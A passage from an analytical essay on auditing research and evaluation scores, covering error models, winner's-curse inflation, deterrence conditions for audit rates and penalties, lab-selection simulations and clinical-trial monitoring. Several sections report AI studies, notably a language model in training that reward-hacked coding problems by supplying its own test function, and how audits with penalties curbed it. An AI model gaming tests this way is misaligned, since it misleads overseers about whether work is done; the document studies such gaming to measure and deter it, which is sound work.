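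Another option is to score every result a second time. If the two errors are independent and equally large, averaging the scores halves the error variance. With *r* = 1, this raises truth-coupling to 0.816, the same as full audits of half the results. But errors that reviewers share don't average out. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calculates that 12 reviewers whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent reviewers.

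### Estimating the noise in real scores

Repeated reviews give a rough estimate of *r*. If two committees score the same papers with independent errors of equal size, their scores should have a correlation of 1/(1 + *r*). The AI conference NeurIPS ran this experiment twice. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.55 across 166 papers in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.586 for final scores in the 2021 experiment, which included 882 papers. These correlations imply that *r* was about 0.8 in 2014 and 0.7 in 2021. Arbuzov cites correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 for repeated reviews at the US National Science Foundation, which imply an *r* of 0.5 to 0.7.

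These estimates are probably too low, because any error both committees make counts as quality. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would agree with each other and still be wrong.

Audits can do better because they compare scores with evidence. You et al. suggest using the variance of the audited scores to estimate Var(*T*), and the variance of the differences between reported and audited scores to estimate Var(Δ). This works only if the audited results are a random sample, and audit errors would distort the estimates. If quality and errors are normal and the true *r* is 1, then 100 random audits will usually give an estimate of *r* between about 0.67 and 1.5, which corresponds to a truth-coupling of 0.63 to 0.77 before any corrections. So 100 audits can measure a venue's truth-coupling to within about 0.07, though correcting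 those 100 scores improves it by less than 0.02.

### Why the top scores are the most inflated

A high score is partly due to quality and partly to a favourable error. Suppose *T* and Δ are independent and normal, and both average zero. The expected true quality of an unaudited result with score *S* is then

$$E[T \mid S] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}\,S = \frac{S}{1+r}.$$

You et al. prove an equivalent result for citation counts. When *r* = 1, a result that scores 20 points above average is on average 10 points better than average, and the other 10 are inflation. A result that scores 40 points above average has, on average, 20 points of inflation. Scores below average are usually too low.

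Picking the highest score makes this worse. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from the decision analysts Smith and Winkler, who gave the effect that name. Three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 too high on average. Arbuzov gives a general formula for the average inflation of the highest of *N* scores:

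$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)\,\frac{r}{1+r}}\;m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. If quality and errors both have a standard deviation of ten points, the winner's average inflation is 18 points among 100 results, 23 among 1,000 and 27 among 10,000. More submissions therefore mean a more inflated winner, even if individual scores get no noisier.

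Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, observed this in AI systems. Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on 600 unused questions by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A statistical model that assumes normally distributed errors predicted the inflation well on average. For rewrites accepted in the first round with 16 questions, it predicted that the measured gains would be 9.0 points too high, and they were 9.1 points too high. Its predictions for individual tasks were off by several points.

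Rescoring the starting and final versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. It used a tenth of the resources of the original scoring. The remaining error was still about as large as a typical gain, so auditing a winner can remove the inflation in its score without showing precisely how good it is.

An author who makes several attempts and submits only the best also inflates the score before the venue sees it. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) cite a case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public ranking platform and released the best. Similar variants tend to make the same mistakes, so picking the best of them inflates the score less than picking the best of as many independent ones. In Yang and Chen's scenarios,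 27 variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

### Auditing the top scores or a random sample

If a venue mainly wants to choose good winners, it should audit the highest scores. The table assumes that true quality has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten points, that errors are normally distributed, and that *r* = 1. The venue audits 10% of a large collection, corrects those scores and then selects the top 1%.

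| Results audited | Unaudited scores | Truth-coupling | Average true quality of the selected 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 0.707 | 18.8 |
| Random 10% | Unchanged | 0.725 | 18.7 |
| Random 10% | Halved | 0.742 | 20.5 |
| Highest-scoring 10% | Unchanged | 0.714 | 26.1 |
| Highest-scoring 10% | Halved | 0.742 | 26.1 |

A venue that knew the true quality of every result could reach an average of 26.7, so auditing the top scores achieves almost all of the possible improvement. Random auditing achieves none of it unless the venue also adjusts the other scores, because most of the selected results are still unaudited ones whose scores are too high by chance.

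The two ways of choosing audits rank differently on truth-coupling. When the venue corrects only the top scores, those scores usually fall, while results just below the cutoff keep their inflated scores and may overtake better work. Halving each unaudited score's distance from the average fixes this, because with *r* = 1 half of that distance is error. The two ways of choosing audits then give the same truth-coupling, since a high score is no more uncertain than a low one when errors are normally distributed. Halving takes no extra work once the venue has estimated *r*, and it lowers the audit rate needed for a truth-coupling of 0.9 from 77% to 62%.

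The venue can also check in stages. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) describes a procedure for picking the best of many AI-written programs. It scores every program on 30 questions and keeps 30 programs, then keeps 15 after 60 questions and eight after 120. It scores only those eight on all 300 questions.

As with any targeted audit, the venue should still choose some of its checks at random. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar mix for audits of how well an organisation's staff understand AI-produced research.

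Even when scores match true quality more closely, close competitors may still be ranked in the wrong order. *CleanScore* (2026) compares small audits of five AI models with a full audit of 200 questions. Audits of 100 mathematics questions put 97% of model pairs in the same order as the full audit, but matched the complete ranking only 62% of the time. Two of the models were one percentage point apart.

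### Errors that lean one way

The sampling formula assumes that errors average zero, but errors in published findings tend to go in one direction. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and found effects about half as large as the originals on average. As with the SCORE replications, the selection of significant results probably explains part of the decline, but a venue that scores published work will still find that the errors tend to be upward.

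If every score were inflated by the same amount, the ranking would be unaffected as long as nobody audited anything. Once the venue corrects some scores, the audited results lose their inflation and fall behind the rest. Let *m* be the average error in standard deviations of true quality. The same derivation as before then gives

$$\text{truth-coupling} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(1-a)\,r+a(1-a)\,m^2}}.$$

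With *r* = 1 and *m* = 1.5, auditing 10% of results lowers truth-coupling from 0.707 to 0.690. The venue can avoid this drop by estimating the average inflation from a random audit and subtracting it from every unaudited score.

One correction for inflation may not suit every field. *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size* (2020) compares four replication projects. In the median replication, the effect was 0.29 times as large as the original in psychology, but 0.86 times in experimental philosophy. A venue that covers several fields would need to audit enough results in each field to estimate its inflation separately.

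### Errors that depend on quality

You and colleagues include deliberate gaming in Δ, yet they assume that Δ is independent of *T*. Authors with weak results have more reason to exaggerate, so the two are probably negatively related. If *k* is the covariance of *T* and Δ divided by Var(*T*), the sampling formula becomes

$$\text{truth-coupling} = \frac{1+(1-a)k}{\sqrt{1+(1-a)(r+2k)}}.$$

With *r* = 1 and *k* = −0.5, truth-coupling without audits is 0.5 instead of 0.707. Auditing 10% raises it to 0.55, a larger gain than when errors are independent, but reaching 0.9 takes an audit rate of 80%. The formula for inflated scores changes too. The expected true quality of an unaudited result becomes

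$$E[T \mid S] = \frac{1+k}{1+r+2k}\,S.$$

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves a version of this for very high scores. When *r* = 1, *k* cancels out and half of the score is still inflation. So if errors are normally distributed, a higher score still indicates better work on average, even when weak authors exaggerate more.

Extreme errors can make high scores a poor guide to true quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are common enough to follow a power law, higher scores can go with lower quality among the top results. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reward used to train an AI system has heavy-tailed errors, the system can earn an extremely high reward without being any more useful. The reward models they measured seemed to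 have milder errors, so their proof describes a possible failure rather than one found in current training.

A few fabrications can fill most of the top places in a venue. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 results have invented scores 60 points above their true quality, while the rest have ordinary errors with a standard deviation of ten points. Truth-coupling falls only from 0.71 to 0.65, but the fabrications take nearly all of the top ten places. A random audit of 100 results would find one fabrication on average, while an audit of the 100 highest scores would almost certainly find all ten.

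## Setting the audit rate and the penalty so that careful work pays

The prospect of an audit can improve even the results that nobody checks, provided that authors expect to lose by exaggerating.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an author can inflate a claim. If the claim stands, the author gains *G* compared with reporting the honest result. If an auditor exposes it, the author gains nothing and loses *L*. The auditor picks the result with probability *a* and finds the fault with probability *d*, so the chance of exposure is *ad*. The expected payoff from inflating the claim is

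$$(1-ad)\,G - ad\,L.$$

Honest reporting has a payoff of zero on this scale. It is at least as good as inflating when *G* is no more than *ad*(*G* + *L*), or

$$a \ge \frac{G}{d\,(G+L)}.$$

If *G* = 1, *L* = 9 and *d* = 0.5, the venue has to audit 20% of results. If *L* rises to 49, 4% is enough. The table gives the audit rate needed when *G* = 1.

| Loss when exposed (*L*) | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.2 |
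|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 19 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 49 | 2% | 4% | 10% |

The first row applies when an audit only corrects the score, or when an author can withdraw an exposed paper and send it elsewhere without penalty. In either case, an author gains by inflating the score unless the venue audits every paper and catches every fault.

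The venue in the example audits 10% of its results. If its auditors find half of the faults, the penalty has to be at least 19 times the gain. A penalty of 19 deters an author who would gain 1, but not one who would gain 3 from a place at the top of the leaderboard. To deter the second author with the same penalty, the venue would need to audit 27% of the top entries, so it has a reason to audit them more often than the rest.

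If inflating the claim also saves the author work worth *K*, the numerator becomes *G* + *K*. With *L* = 9, *d* = 0.5 and *K* = 0.5, the required audit rate rises from 20% to 30%. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI agents whose proposals are subject to audit, also includes the effort of careful work and of inflating the claim, but its published condition subtracts the two in the wrong order. The paper's own payoffs lead to the version given here.

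*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends raising *d* instead of hiring more auditors. In its example, an auditor inspects eight of a company's 20 controls each year and finds 80% of the faults in those eight, so the chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one year and 69% over three. But *a* and *d* are multiplied in the formula, so doubling either has the same effect, and it's better to raise whichever costs less. The exception is that no audit rate or penalty will deter a fault that the check can't find at all, such as a consistent fabrication when auditors only trace numbers to files.

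Authors who can make several attempts in secret are also harder to deter. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* considers a data owner who wants to hide ten bad items among 1,000 from a random 10% sample. If the owner can register the data five times and reveal only the best draw, the chance that the sample misses all ten rises from 35% to 88%. A venue therefore has to know who is submitting and how often, because even a severe penalty does little to deter an author who can start again under a new name.

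### Limits on the penalty

By the formula alone, the cheapest policy is to audit almost nobody and punish ruthlessly. With *L* = 999 and *d* = 0.5, two audits per 1,000 results would be enough. One problem with this is that auditors make mistakes. Suppose an audit wrongly condemns an honest result with probability *w*, and its author also loses *L*. Honesty then costs *awL* on average, and the condition becomes

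$$a \ge \frac{G}{d\,(G+L) - wL}.$$

If *w* is 10%, the required audit rate rises from 20% to 24% for *L* = 9, and from 4% to 5% for *L* = 49. If auditors condemn honest and inflated results equally often, no penalty can deter people from inflating their results.

Larger penalties don't reduce the total harm to honest authors, either. Suppose all 1,000 authors are honest and the venue uses these two audit rates. With *L* = 9, it wrongly punishes about 24 authors, who lose about 220 units in total, compared with five authors who lose about 244 in total with *L* = 49. The larger penalty requires about 190 fewer audits and concentrates the harm on fewer people.

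Careful authors also make errors, and sound findings sometimes fail to replicate. About half of the replications in the SCORE survey failed, but few people would call half of those authors dishonest. A venue could reserve heavy penalties for faults that careful authors can avoid, such as reporting a number that appears in no log, and only correct the record for other failures.

Punishment also harms the auditor. *Audit Games* (2013), which models audits such as a hospital's checks on its employees, includes a harm to the auditor that increases with the severity of the punishment. A venue that bars an author has to handle the appeal and also loses the author's good papers. It may therefore hesitate to use a drastic penalty, and authors who expect this will treat *L* as small.

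### Telling authors about the audit

The *a* in the condition is the audit rate that authors expect. If the venue audits 20% of results but authors believe it audits 2%, they will act as if the rate were 2%. The venue should therefore announce the rate and the penalties before authors start work, but choose which results to audit at random. *Audit Games* similarly assumes that the auditor commits to a policy the other side can learn.

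The commitment to audit has to be binding, because a successful audit programme soon looks like a waste of money. If every author is honest, the audits find nothing and the venue is tempted to stop, but once it does, authors can again gain by inflating their claims.

Suppose an audit costs the venue 1 unit, exposing an inflated claim is worth 10, and *d* = 0.5. If the venue decides afresh each time, an audit is worth its cost only when at least 20% of claims are inflated. In equilibrium, authors inflate 20% of claims, and the venue audits just often enough to make them indifferent between inflating a claim and reporting it accurately. A larger penalty lets the venue audit less, but authors still inflate 20% of claims. According to *Proof of Sampling* (2024), most decentralised computer systems have an equilibrium of this kind, where each participant does best by cheating some of the time.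 The paper proposes a sampling protocol for AI services in which honesty is the only equilibrium. A research venue can avoid the problem by fixing the number of audits before submissions open and drawing the sample in public.

### When polish pays better than care

Authors rarely choose simply between honesty and fraud. They also decide how much time to spend making the work sound and how much to spend making it look good. You and colleagues model this choice. If *e* is the share of effort that goes into sound work, the author maximises

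$$f(e) + (1-a)\,\gamma\,(1-e),$$

where *f* is the reward for sound work, which has diminishing returns, and γ is the reward for polish when nobody audits the result. The best *e* is the point where the marginal reward for sound work, *f*′(*e*), equals (1 − *a*)γ. If (1 − *a*)γ is at least *f*′(0), then even the first hour of careful work pays less than an hour of polishing, and the author does no careful work at all.

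They give no numerical case, so take *f*(*e*) = 2*e* − *e*². The best share is then

$$e^* = 1 - \frac{(1-a)\gamma}{2},$$

or zero if that is negative. With γ = 1 and a 10% audit rate, authors put 55% of their effort into sound work. If AI writing tools raise γ to 2.5, that share falls to zero. It stays there until the audit rate exceeds 20%, and getting back to 55% would take an audit rate of 64%.

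The collapse condition doesn't depend on how noisy the scores are now, so a venue with high truth-coupling could be close to collapse without anyone knowing. Even if claims and the ease of imitation keep growing while the capacity to check claims stays fixed, whether effort collapses depends on the shape of *f*. You et al. therefore go too far in calling collapse under these conditions "a mathematical inevitability". If *f*(*e*) = 2√*e*, the first bit of careful work is so valuable that effort never reaches zero. With γ = 2.5 and a 10% audit rate, effort is still 20%.

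Their audits also carry no penalty beyond stopping polish from earning anything. If an audit also imposed a penalty of *L*(1 − *e*) on the author, more polish would mean a larger loss. In the first example, with γ = 2.5 and a 10% audit rate, setting *L* = 9 would raise careful effort from zero to about a third.

### A test in AI training

Training an AI model makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so researchers can vary the audit rate and penalty and measure the effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* with a small language model and a set of programming problems. The model earned 3.5 points for passing a quick test and 0.5 for working code that failed it. It could also pass by supplying its own test function, without solving the problem. The model cheated this way in about 24% of its answers at the start, and in about 53% after 40 training steps without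 audits.

Li and colleagues audited a random third of passing answers by running the full set of tests, and gave any exposed cheat −2.5 points. Compared with an honest failure, cheating therefore gained 3 points if it went undetected and lost 3 if it was exposed. With perfect detection, the deterrence condition requires an audit rate of 50%. At the one-third rate, the cheating rate ended at 46–56%, about the same as with no audits.

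Auditing a third of the passing answers did work when Li and colleagues started with the problems that had the fewest passes. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so a passing answer gets the biggest boost when few others pass. This approach also took about half as many audits, because the researchers audited a set share of passing answers and fewer answers passed once cheating stopped. With the same targeting, auditing 20% of passes was enough, but 10% was not.

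Taking away the gain from cheating without adding a penalty often failed to stop it. In one comparison, the researchers audited the eight problems with the fewest passes at each step. The final cheating rate was 46% when exposed cheats received the same 0.5 points as an ordinary failure, and 0.04% when they received −2.5. In three runs without a penalty, the final rates were 21%, 1% and 8% even though the researchers audited every pass. This fits the first row of the table, where a full audit only makes cheating no better than honesty.

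A heavier penalty couldn't fully replace the missing audits. With a 10% audit rate and −11.5 points for each cheat caught, cheating fell to 2%, rose to 10% by the end of training, and reached 45% soon after the researchers resumed it. These results come from short runs with small models and a reliable auditor. A model in training also differs from an author, who can read the rules and change their behavior before anyone imposes a penalty.

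### Careless labs that escape

Quality can decline even if no author responds to incentives, because careless labs publish more and train more successors. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 labs, each with an effort level *e* between 1 and 100. Low-effort labs start studies more often and produce more false positives, meaning that they report effects that aren't real. Each lab has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and its false-positive rate is

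$$\alpha = \frac{0.8}{1 + 0.2\,e}.$$

The false-positive rate is 5% at the starting effort of 75 and 67% at the minimum of 1. Only one hypothesis in ten is true, and labs can publish new findings only if they are positive. By these formulas, a lab at minimum effort publishes almost nine times as many new findings as a lab at the starting effort, and 88% of them are false, compared with 36% at the starting effort. In each round, an old lab closes and a successful one founds a replacement that copies its effort, with an occasional small change. Over many rounds, effort falls to the minimum.

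Smaldino and McElreath then let labs replicate one another's findings. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the value of that finding. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort fell to the minimum, though more slowly.

They explain this with a simpler simulation of careful and careless labs. With enough replication, careful labs could do better than careless ones on average. But some careless labs escaped punishment by luck and had the highest totals. The most successful labs started the new ones, so the lucky labs' habits spread. An audit can therefore meet the deterrence condition, which compares averages, and still fail where only the top performers get jobs and funding.

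Replication in this model is a weaker check than an independent audit because the labs check one another, and their checks get worse as their effort falls. A lab at minimum effort confirms a false finding two times out of three. Even a careful lab fails to confirm a true finding 20% of the time, so the huge penalty also punishes labs whose findings were true. Smaldino and McElreath warn against punishing failed replications harshly.

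Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) audited the simulation in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*. Kohrt rebuilt it from the published description before looking at the original code. The new version matched four of the five figures. The fifth differed because a coding error in the original stopped labs from using their own evolved replication rates. The error didn't affect the runs with fixed replication rates. With the error corrected, labs replicated almost constantly for a period before returning to careless new studies. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction, and their conclusion still holds.

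Changing who gets funded may work better than punishing failures. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, simulated funders who exclude labs with high false-positive rates and choose at random among the rest. This reduced false discoveries even though labs that published more still produced more successor labs. Funders would need to measure those rates, perhaps by auditing labs' past work.

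### Audits of whole labs

In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) added audits to the same basic simulation. At regular intervals, auditors picked one lab at random from those with at least 50 papers and no previous audit. They learned the lab's true false-positive rate and closed the lab if that rate was among the worst third. The audited lab and its "parent" and "child" labs each raised their effort by five points. The researchers ran each scenario 500 times and counted the runs that avoided a collapse to the maximum false-positive rate of 67%.

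| Papers audited | Runs that avoided the collapse | Cost per published paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | None |
| 0.59% | 18.0% | $52 |
| 1.35% | 71.4% | $118 |
| 1.94% | 95.0% | $169 |

These audit rates are much lower than the deterrence condition would usually require, mainly because Barnett and colleagues assumed that behaviour would improve instead of deriving the improvement from the threat of a penalty. The next table shows how much this assumption matters. Each row changes one part of the scenario with a 71.4% success rate.

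| Change | Runs that avoided the collapse |
|---|---|
| No lab raises its effort after an audit | 0.4% |
| Only the audited lab raises its effort | 5.3% |
| Only related labs raise their effort | 42.6% |
| Labs raise their effort by one point instead of five | 100% |
| Labs raise their effort by ten points | 9.3% |
| Auditors close no labs | 90.0% |
| Auditors also pick labs with 25–49 papers | 39.5% |
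| Auditors' counts of false positives contain errors of up to about 20% | 76.4% |
| Labs start with an effort of 50 or 10 instead of 75 | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from related labs, which outnumber the audited ones. One sentence in the paper says the audited labs' response matters more, but the paper's results show the opposite. Becoming much more careful backfires because a lab then publishes less and founds fewer new labs.

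The audits worked better without closures, but this doesn't show that penalties are unnecessary, because the simulated labs improve after an audit whether or not they face a penalty. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real labs may respond only if an audit could have serious consequences, though they suggest that a poor report might be serious enough.

In the last row, an effort of 50 corresponds to a false-positive rate of 7%, only slightly worse than the usual starting point of 5%, yet every run collapsed. Audits at this rate could preserve good practice but not restore it. Barnett and colleagues say that real research may already be in the worse position, in which case it would need many more audits.

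They estimate that auditing 1.94% of the papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health, about 1,800 a year, would cost $15.9 million. That is one month of an auditor's salary per audited paper. But in their methods section they describe one auditor-month for every ten audited papers, which would cost about $1.6 million, or $17 per published paper. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up and running the system.

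The paper's abstract also reports that audits reduced false positives from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers. This result comes from a different scenario than the 1.94% audit rate and its cost, though people often quote them together. In this scenario, auditors looked for visible mistakes, which appeared in a quarter of the papers with false positives. They audited a lab every 200 rounds instead of every 50, and labs made smaller improvements. Only 52.8% of those runs avoided the collapse. Results varied widely between runs, from 4.2 to 34.9 false positives per 100 papers with audits and from 12.3 to 41.5 without.

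### Temporary audits with lasting effects

Barnett and colleagues' audits continue throughout the simulation. In the game between authors and reviewers that Liu and colleagues analyse, a temporary policy can be enough. Authors choose between exploratory research and cheaper work designed to please reviewers. Reviewers either check papers carefully or judge them by superficial signs. Let *x* be the share of authors who write to please, and *y* the share of reviews that are superficial. In the main numerical example, the advantage of writing to please is

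$$-0.1 + 0.4\,y,$$

and the advantage of superficial reviewing is

$$-0.2 + 0.4\,x.$$

Authors therefore do better by writing to please once more than 25% of reviews are superficial, and reviewers do better by reviewing superficially once more than half of authors write to please. Each habit encourages the other, so both eventually take over or both die out, depending on how common they are at the start. The venue accepts 65% of papers either way, but in the example the accepted work is worth 40% less if the habits take over, a loss that wouldn't show up in a count of publications.

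Now suppose outside auditors carefully assess a share *a* of submissions and decide their outcomes. The authors' advantage becomes

$$-0.1 + 0.4\,(1-a)\,y.$$

Even if every review outside the audit is superficial, exploratory work rewards authors more once the audit rate *a* exceeds 75%. A permanent audit above that rate will eventually restore careful work from any mixed starting point. Auditing 10% of submissions does very little, since it raises the authors' tipping point only from 25% to 28% superficial reviews.

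The audit can end once fewer than half of authors write to please and fewer than 25% of reviews are superficial. Below both tipping points, authors and reviewers each have a reason to keep improving without it. Sometimes it can end sooner. Liu and colleagues simulated a temporary reward for careful reviewing, starting with 80% of authors writing to please and 80% of reviews superficial. The reward had to last 43 units of model time, which don't correspond to months or years. If we apply their equations to a temporary audit of every submission from the same starting point, about 33 units are enough. By then two thirds of the ordinary reviews are still superficial, but only 13% of authors write to please. With so few doing so, reviewers do better by reviewing carefully, and careful reviewing continues to spread.

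An audit on this scale would need many outside auditors, at least for a time. It also works only if careful review makes exploratory work the better choice for authors. When Liu and colleagues let authors who write to please submit twice as many papers, writing to please was still the better strategy even under careful review. In that version of the game, auditing every submission wouldn't change authors' behaviour, no matter how long the audit lasted.

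## What audit programmes in science have done and found

Regulators and funders have audited clinical trials for almost fifty years, much longer than anyone has audited ordinary laboratories or economics papers.

### Government audits of clinical trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell new drugs, began auditing trial data in 1977. Its reviewers examine the data that companies submit, and its inspectors visit trial sites (the hospitals and clinics that treat the patients) to look for sloppy work or misconduct. According to an account by FDA officials, published by the National Academies, clinical and statistical reviewers often spent at least half their time on an application judging whether its data were valid.

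Glick reports in *Much Needs to Be Done to Reduce Inappropriate Research Practices* that serious deficiencies in trials fell from 12% to 6% between 1977 and 1989. Glick, a management adviser who has argued for data audits since the 1970s, credits the audits with this improvement, but doesn't define a serious deficiency or say how many inspections each figure is based on.

The fall could have had other causes. Drug companies may have trained their investigators better over those twelve years, or inspectors may have changed what they counted as serious. The mix of sites they visited may also have changed. Suppose inspectors find serious problems at 20% of the sites they visit after a complaint and 4% of those they visit routinely. If the share of visits that follow complaints drops from half to one in eight, the overall rate drops from 12% to 6%, even though no site has changed its behaviour.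 To rule out such explanations, the FDA would have needed a group of similar trials that it didn't audit.

The National Cancer Institute (NCI) funds trials through about a dozen groups of hospitals, and each group audits its own members. One of them, the Cancer and Leukemia Group B, audited every member institution three times over roughly nine years. Its auditors checked the records of more than 2,300 patients in 459 audits, about five per audit, and found two cases of scientific impropriety (0.4% of audits). This is probably an undercount, because such a small sample can easily miss a single invented patient.

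The group's members also got better at following trial protocols and administrative rules, and Glick reports a marked drop in deficiencies over seven years of NCI audits. These improvements are consistent with audits working, since members knew that auditors would return. But every institution was audited, so again there was no unaudited group for comparison.

A failed inspection can change the FDA's decision about a drug without changing the published record. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015) examined 78 publications from trials in which the FDA had found significant violations. Only three mentioned the problems, and no later correction or retraction acknowledged the main ones. Slate (2015) describes a trial called RECORD 4, which tested the anti-clotting drug rivaroxaban. The FDA inspected 16 of its sites or obtained outside audits of them, and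 eight had problems so serious that their data were unusable. The agency declared the whole trial unreliable, but the paper in *The Lancet* still carried no warning. (If the FDA picked sites that looked suspicious, half is an overestimate for the trial as a whole.)

### Full and partial checks of trial data

Trial organisers also do their own checking, known as *monitoring*, while the trial is under way. Much of it is *source data verification*, in which a monitor compares the trial's forms with patients' medical records. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2005 survey of Swedish drug companies that put the cost of this work at $90 million for one programme of late-stage trials.

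Reduced monitoring may work as well as extensive monitoring. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 trials to one or the other. At sites with extensive monitoring, monitors checked every patient's data against the source. At sites with reduced monitoring, they usually confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other key data for as few as a fifth of patients, or half if the site had noticeable problems.

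Pairs of auditors who didn't know which kind of monitoring a site had received examined the records of 1,618 patients. They looked for major faults in consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of outcomes and reporting of harms. They found that 996 patients (62%) had at least one major fault, with no clear difference between the two kinds of monitoring. At best, extensive monitoring could have lowered that share by about eight percentage points, and it took 2.7 times as much time on site as the other kind.

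Brosteanu and colleagues had planned for faults in only 5–10% of patients. The share ranged from 18% to 99% depending on the trial, so a trial's design probably mattered far more than how intensively its data were checked. The researchers suspect that complicated or overly specific protocols caused many of the faults. The study excluded high-risk trials, where even the reduced plan would have required nearly full monitoring.

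Many of these faults may have no effect on a trial's conclusion. The organisers of two cancer trials verified the data late in the trial or after the first results, so the results before and after verification can be compared. Tudur Smith and colleagues studied a British trial with 533 patients. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) describes ICON6, a trial of the ovarian cancer drug cediranib, whose maker wanted to use the results to apply for approval. In the table, a ratio above 1 favours the new treatment in the British trial, while a ratio below 1 favours it in ICON6. Brackets show 95% intervals.

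| Trial and outcome | Before the full check | After the full check |
|---|---|---|
| British trial, survival | 1.18 (0.99–1.42) | 1.18 (0.99–1.41) |
| British trial, survival without progression | 1.29 (1.08–1.54) | 1.30 (1.09–1.54) |
| British trial, tumour response | 2.45 (1.49–4.04) | 1.67 (1.04–2.68) |
| ICON6, survival without progression | 0.57 (0.45–0.74) | 0.57 (0.44–0.73) |

In the British trial, the check found 29 deaths missing from the original data and 13 discrepancies in dates of death. The survival result barely changed, because these errors were about equally common in both treatment groups. The tumour response result changed much more, because response depends on how someone reads a scan and the two sets of data didn't contain all the same scans. The full check also missed 35 scans that the original data included and four ineligible patients whom the organisers had already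 identified. Matching patients against the national death register gave almost the same survival result without visits to hospitals.

Checkers spent 594 visit days on the ICON6 cancer trial and raised 3,253 queries, or 6.7 per patient. A separate comparison of the forms with the database found errors in 36 of 7,686 key entries (0.47%), mostly in reports of serious side effects. For less important entries, the team checked a 5% sample of patients and planned to check everyone if more than 0.5% of the entries were wrong. The error rate was 0.18%, so they stopped there. Having independent radiologists reread the scans changed the results more than checking the records did. It moved the hazard ratio for progression from 0.57 to 0.64, though the drug still appeared to work.

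These two trials contained mostly random errors, which tend to cancel out, unlike errors that favour one treatment. Site visits don't always expose fabrication. Tudur Smith and colleagues mention a stroke trial in which one site invented data on 438 patients. On-site monitors missed this, and the organisers first detected it by analysing the data centrally.

Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* reviews eight studies that compared ways of monitoring. The evidence that risk-based monitoring finds about as many major problems as extensive visits is of moderate certainty, and the evidence for most of the review's other conclusions is of low or very low certainty. One of the studies covered 4,371 participants in an HIV trial at 196 sites. Monitors found major or critical problems in 6.4% of participants at sites with annual visits, compared with 3.8% at sites that relied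 on central and local checks. The visits cost an extra $2.0 million, or roughly $36,000 for each additional participant found to have a problem, if the two groups were about the same size. None of the problems that went unnoticed seriously affected safety or the trial's validity.

Checking selected entries gave a similar result in a study of 137,008 data values from six other trials. *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles* reports that the errors this check missed would not have changed any trial's outcome. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, also favours some alternatives to visits, citing evidence that central statistical monitoring improves several measures of data quality.

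### Ireland's laboratory audits

In 2014 Science Foundation Ireland, the country's leading research funder, announced that it would extend audits to ordinary laboratories. Pesquisa FAPESP's *External audits to control misconduct* describes the plan. Consulting firms would check whether universities had proper procedures for handling misconduct and had followed them. They would also pick some projects at random and examine how researchers had recorded and analysed their data, and sometimes the evidence behind published papers. Some Irish scientists doubted that the auditors would know enough science to check more than formalities. John Ioannidis, who studies research quality at Stanford, doubted that the sample would be large enough to make a difference.

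Science Foundation Ireland's programme became more of a review than an audit. The foundation's *Research Integrity* describes two parts. In a data provenance review, outside experts use part of a project's mid-term progress meeting to ask how the team produced, analysed and stored a particular dataset, and to discuss training and supervision. Separately, independent evaluators assess an institution's policies on research integrity and whether these reach individual researchers.

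A team knows about its mid-term meeting in advance and can prepare for it. University College Cork's guidance, *Data Provenance (SFI)*, recommends slides that show who is responsible for the data, how the team checks data quality and how each item can be traced to its origin. Preparing these slides could lead a careful team to find a gap in its records, but the presentation is less likely to expose a team with something to hide, because the presenters can choose what to emphasise.

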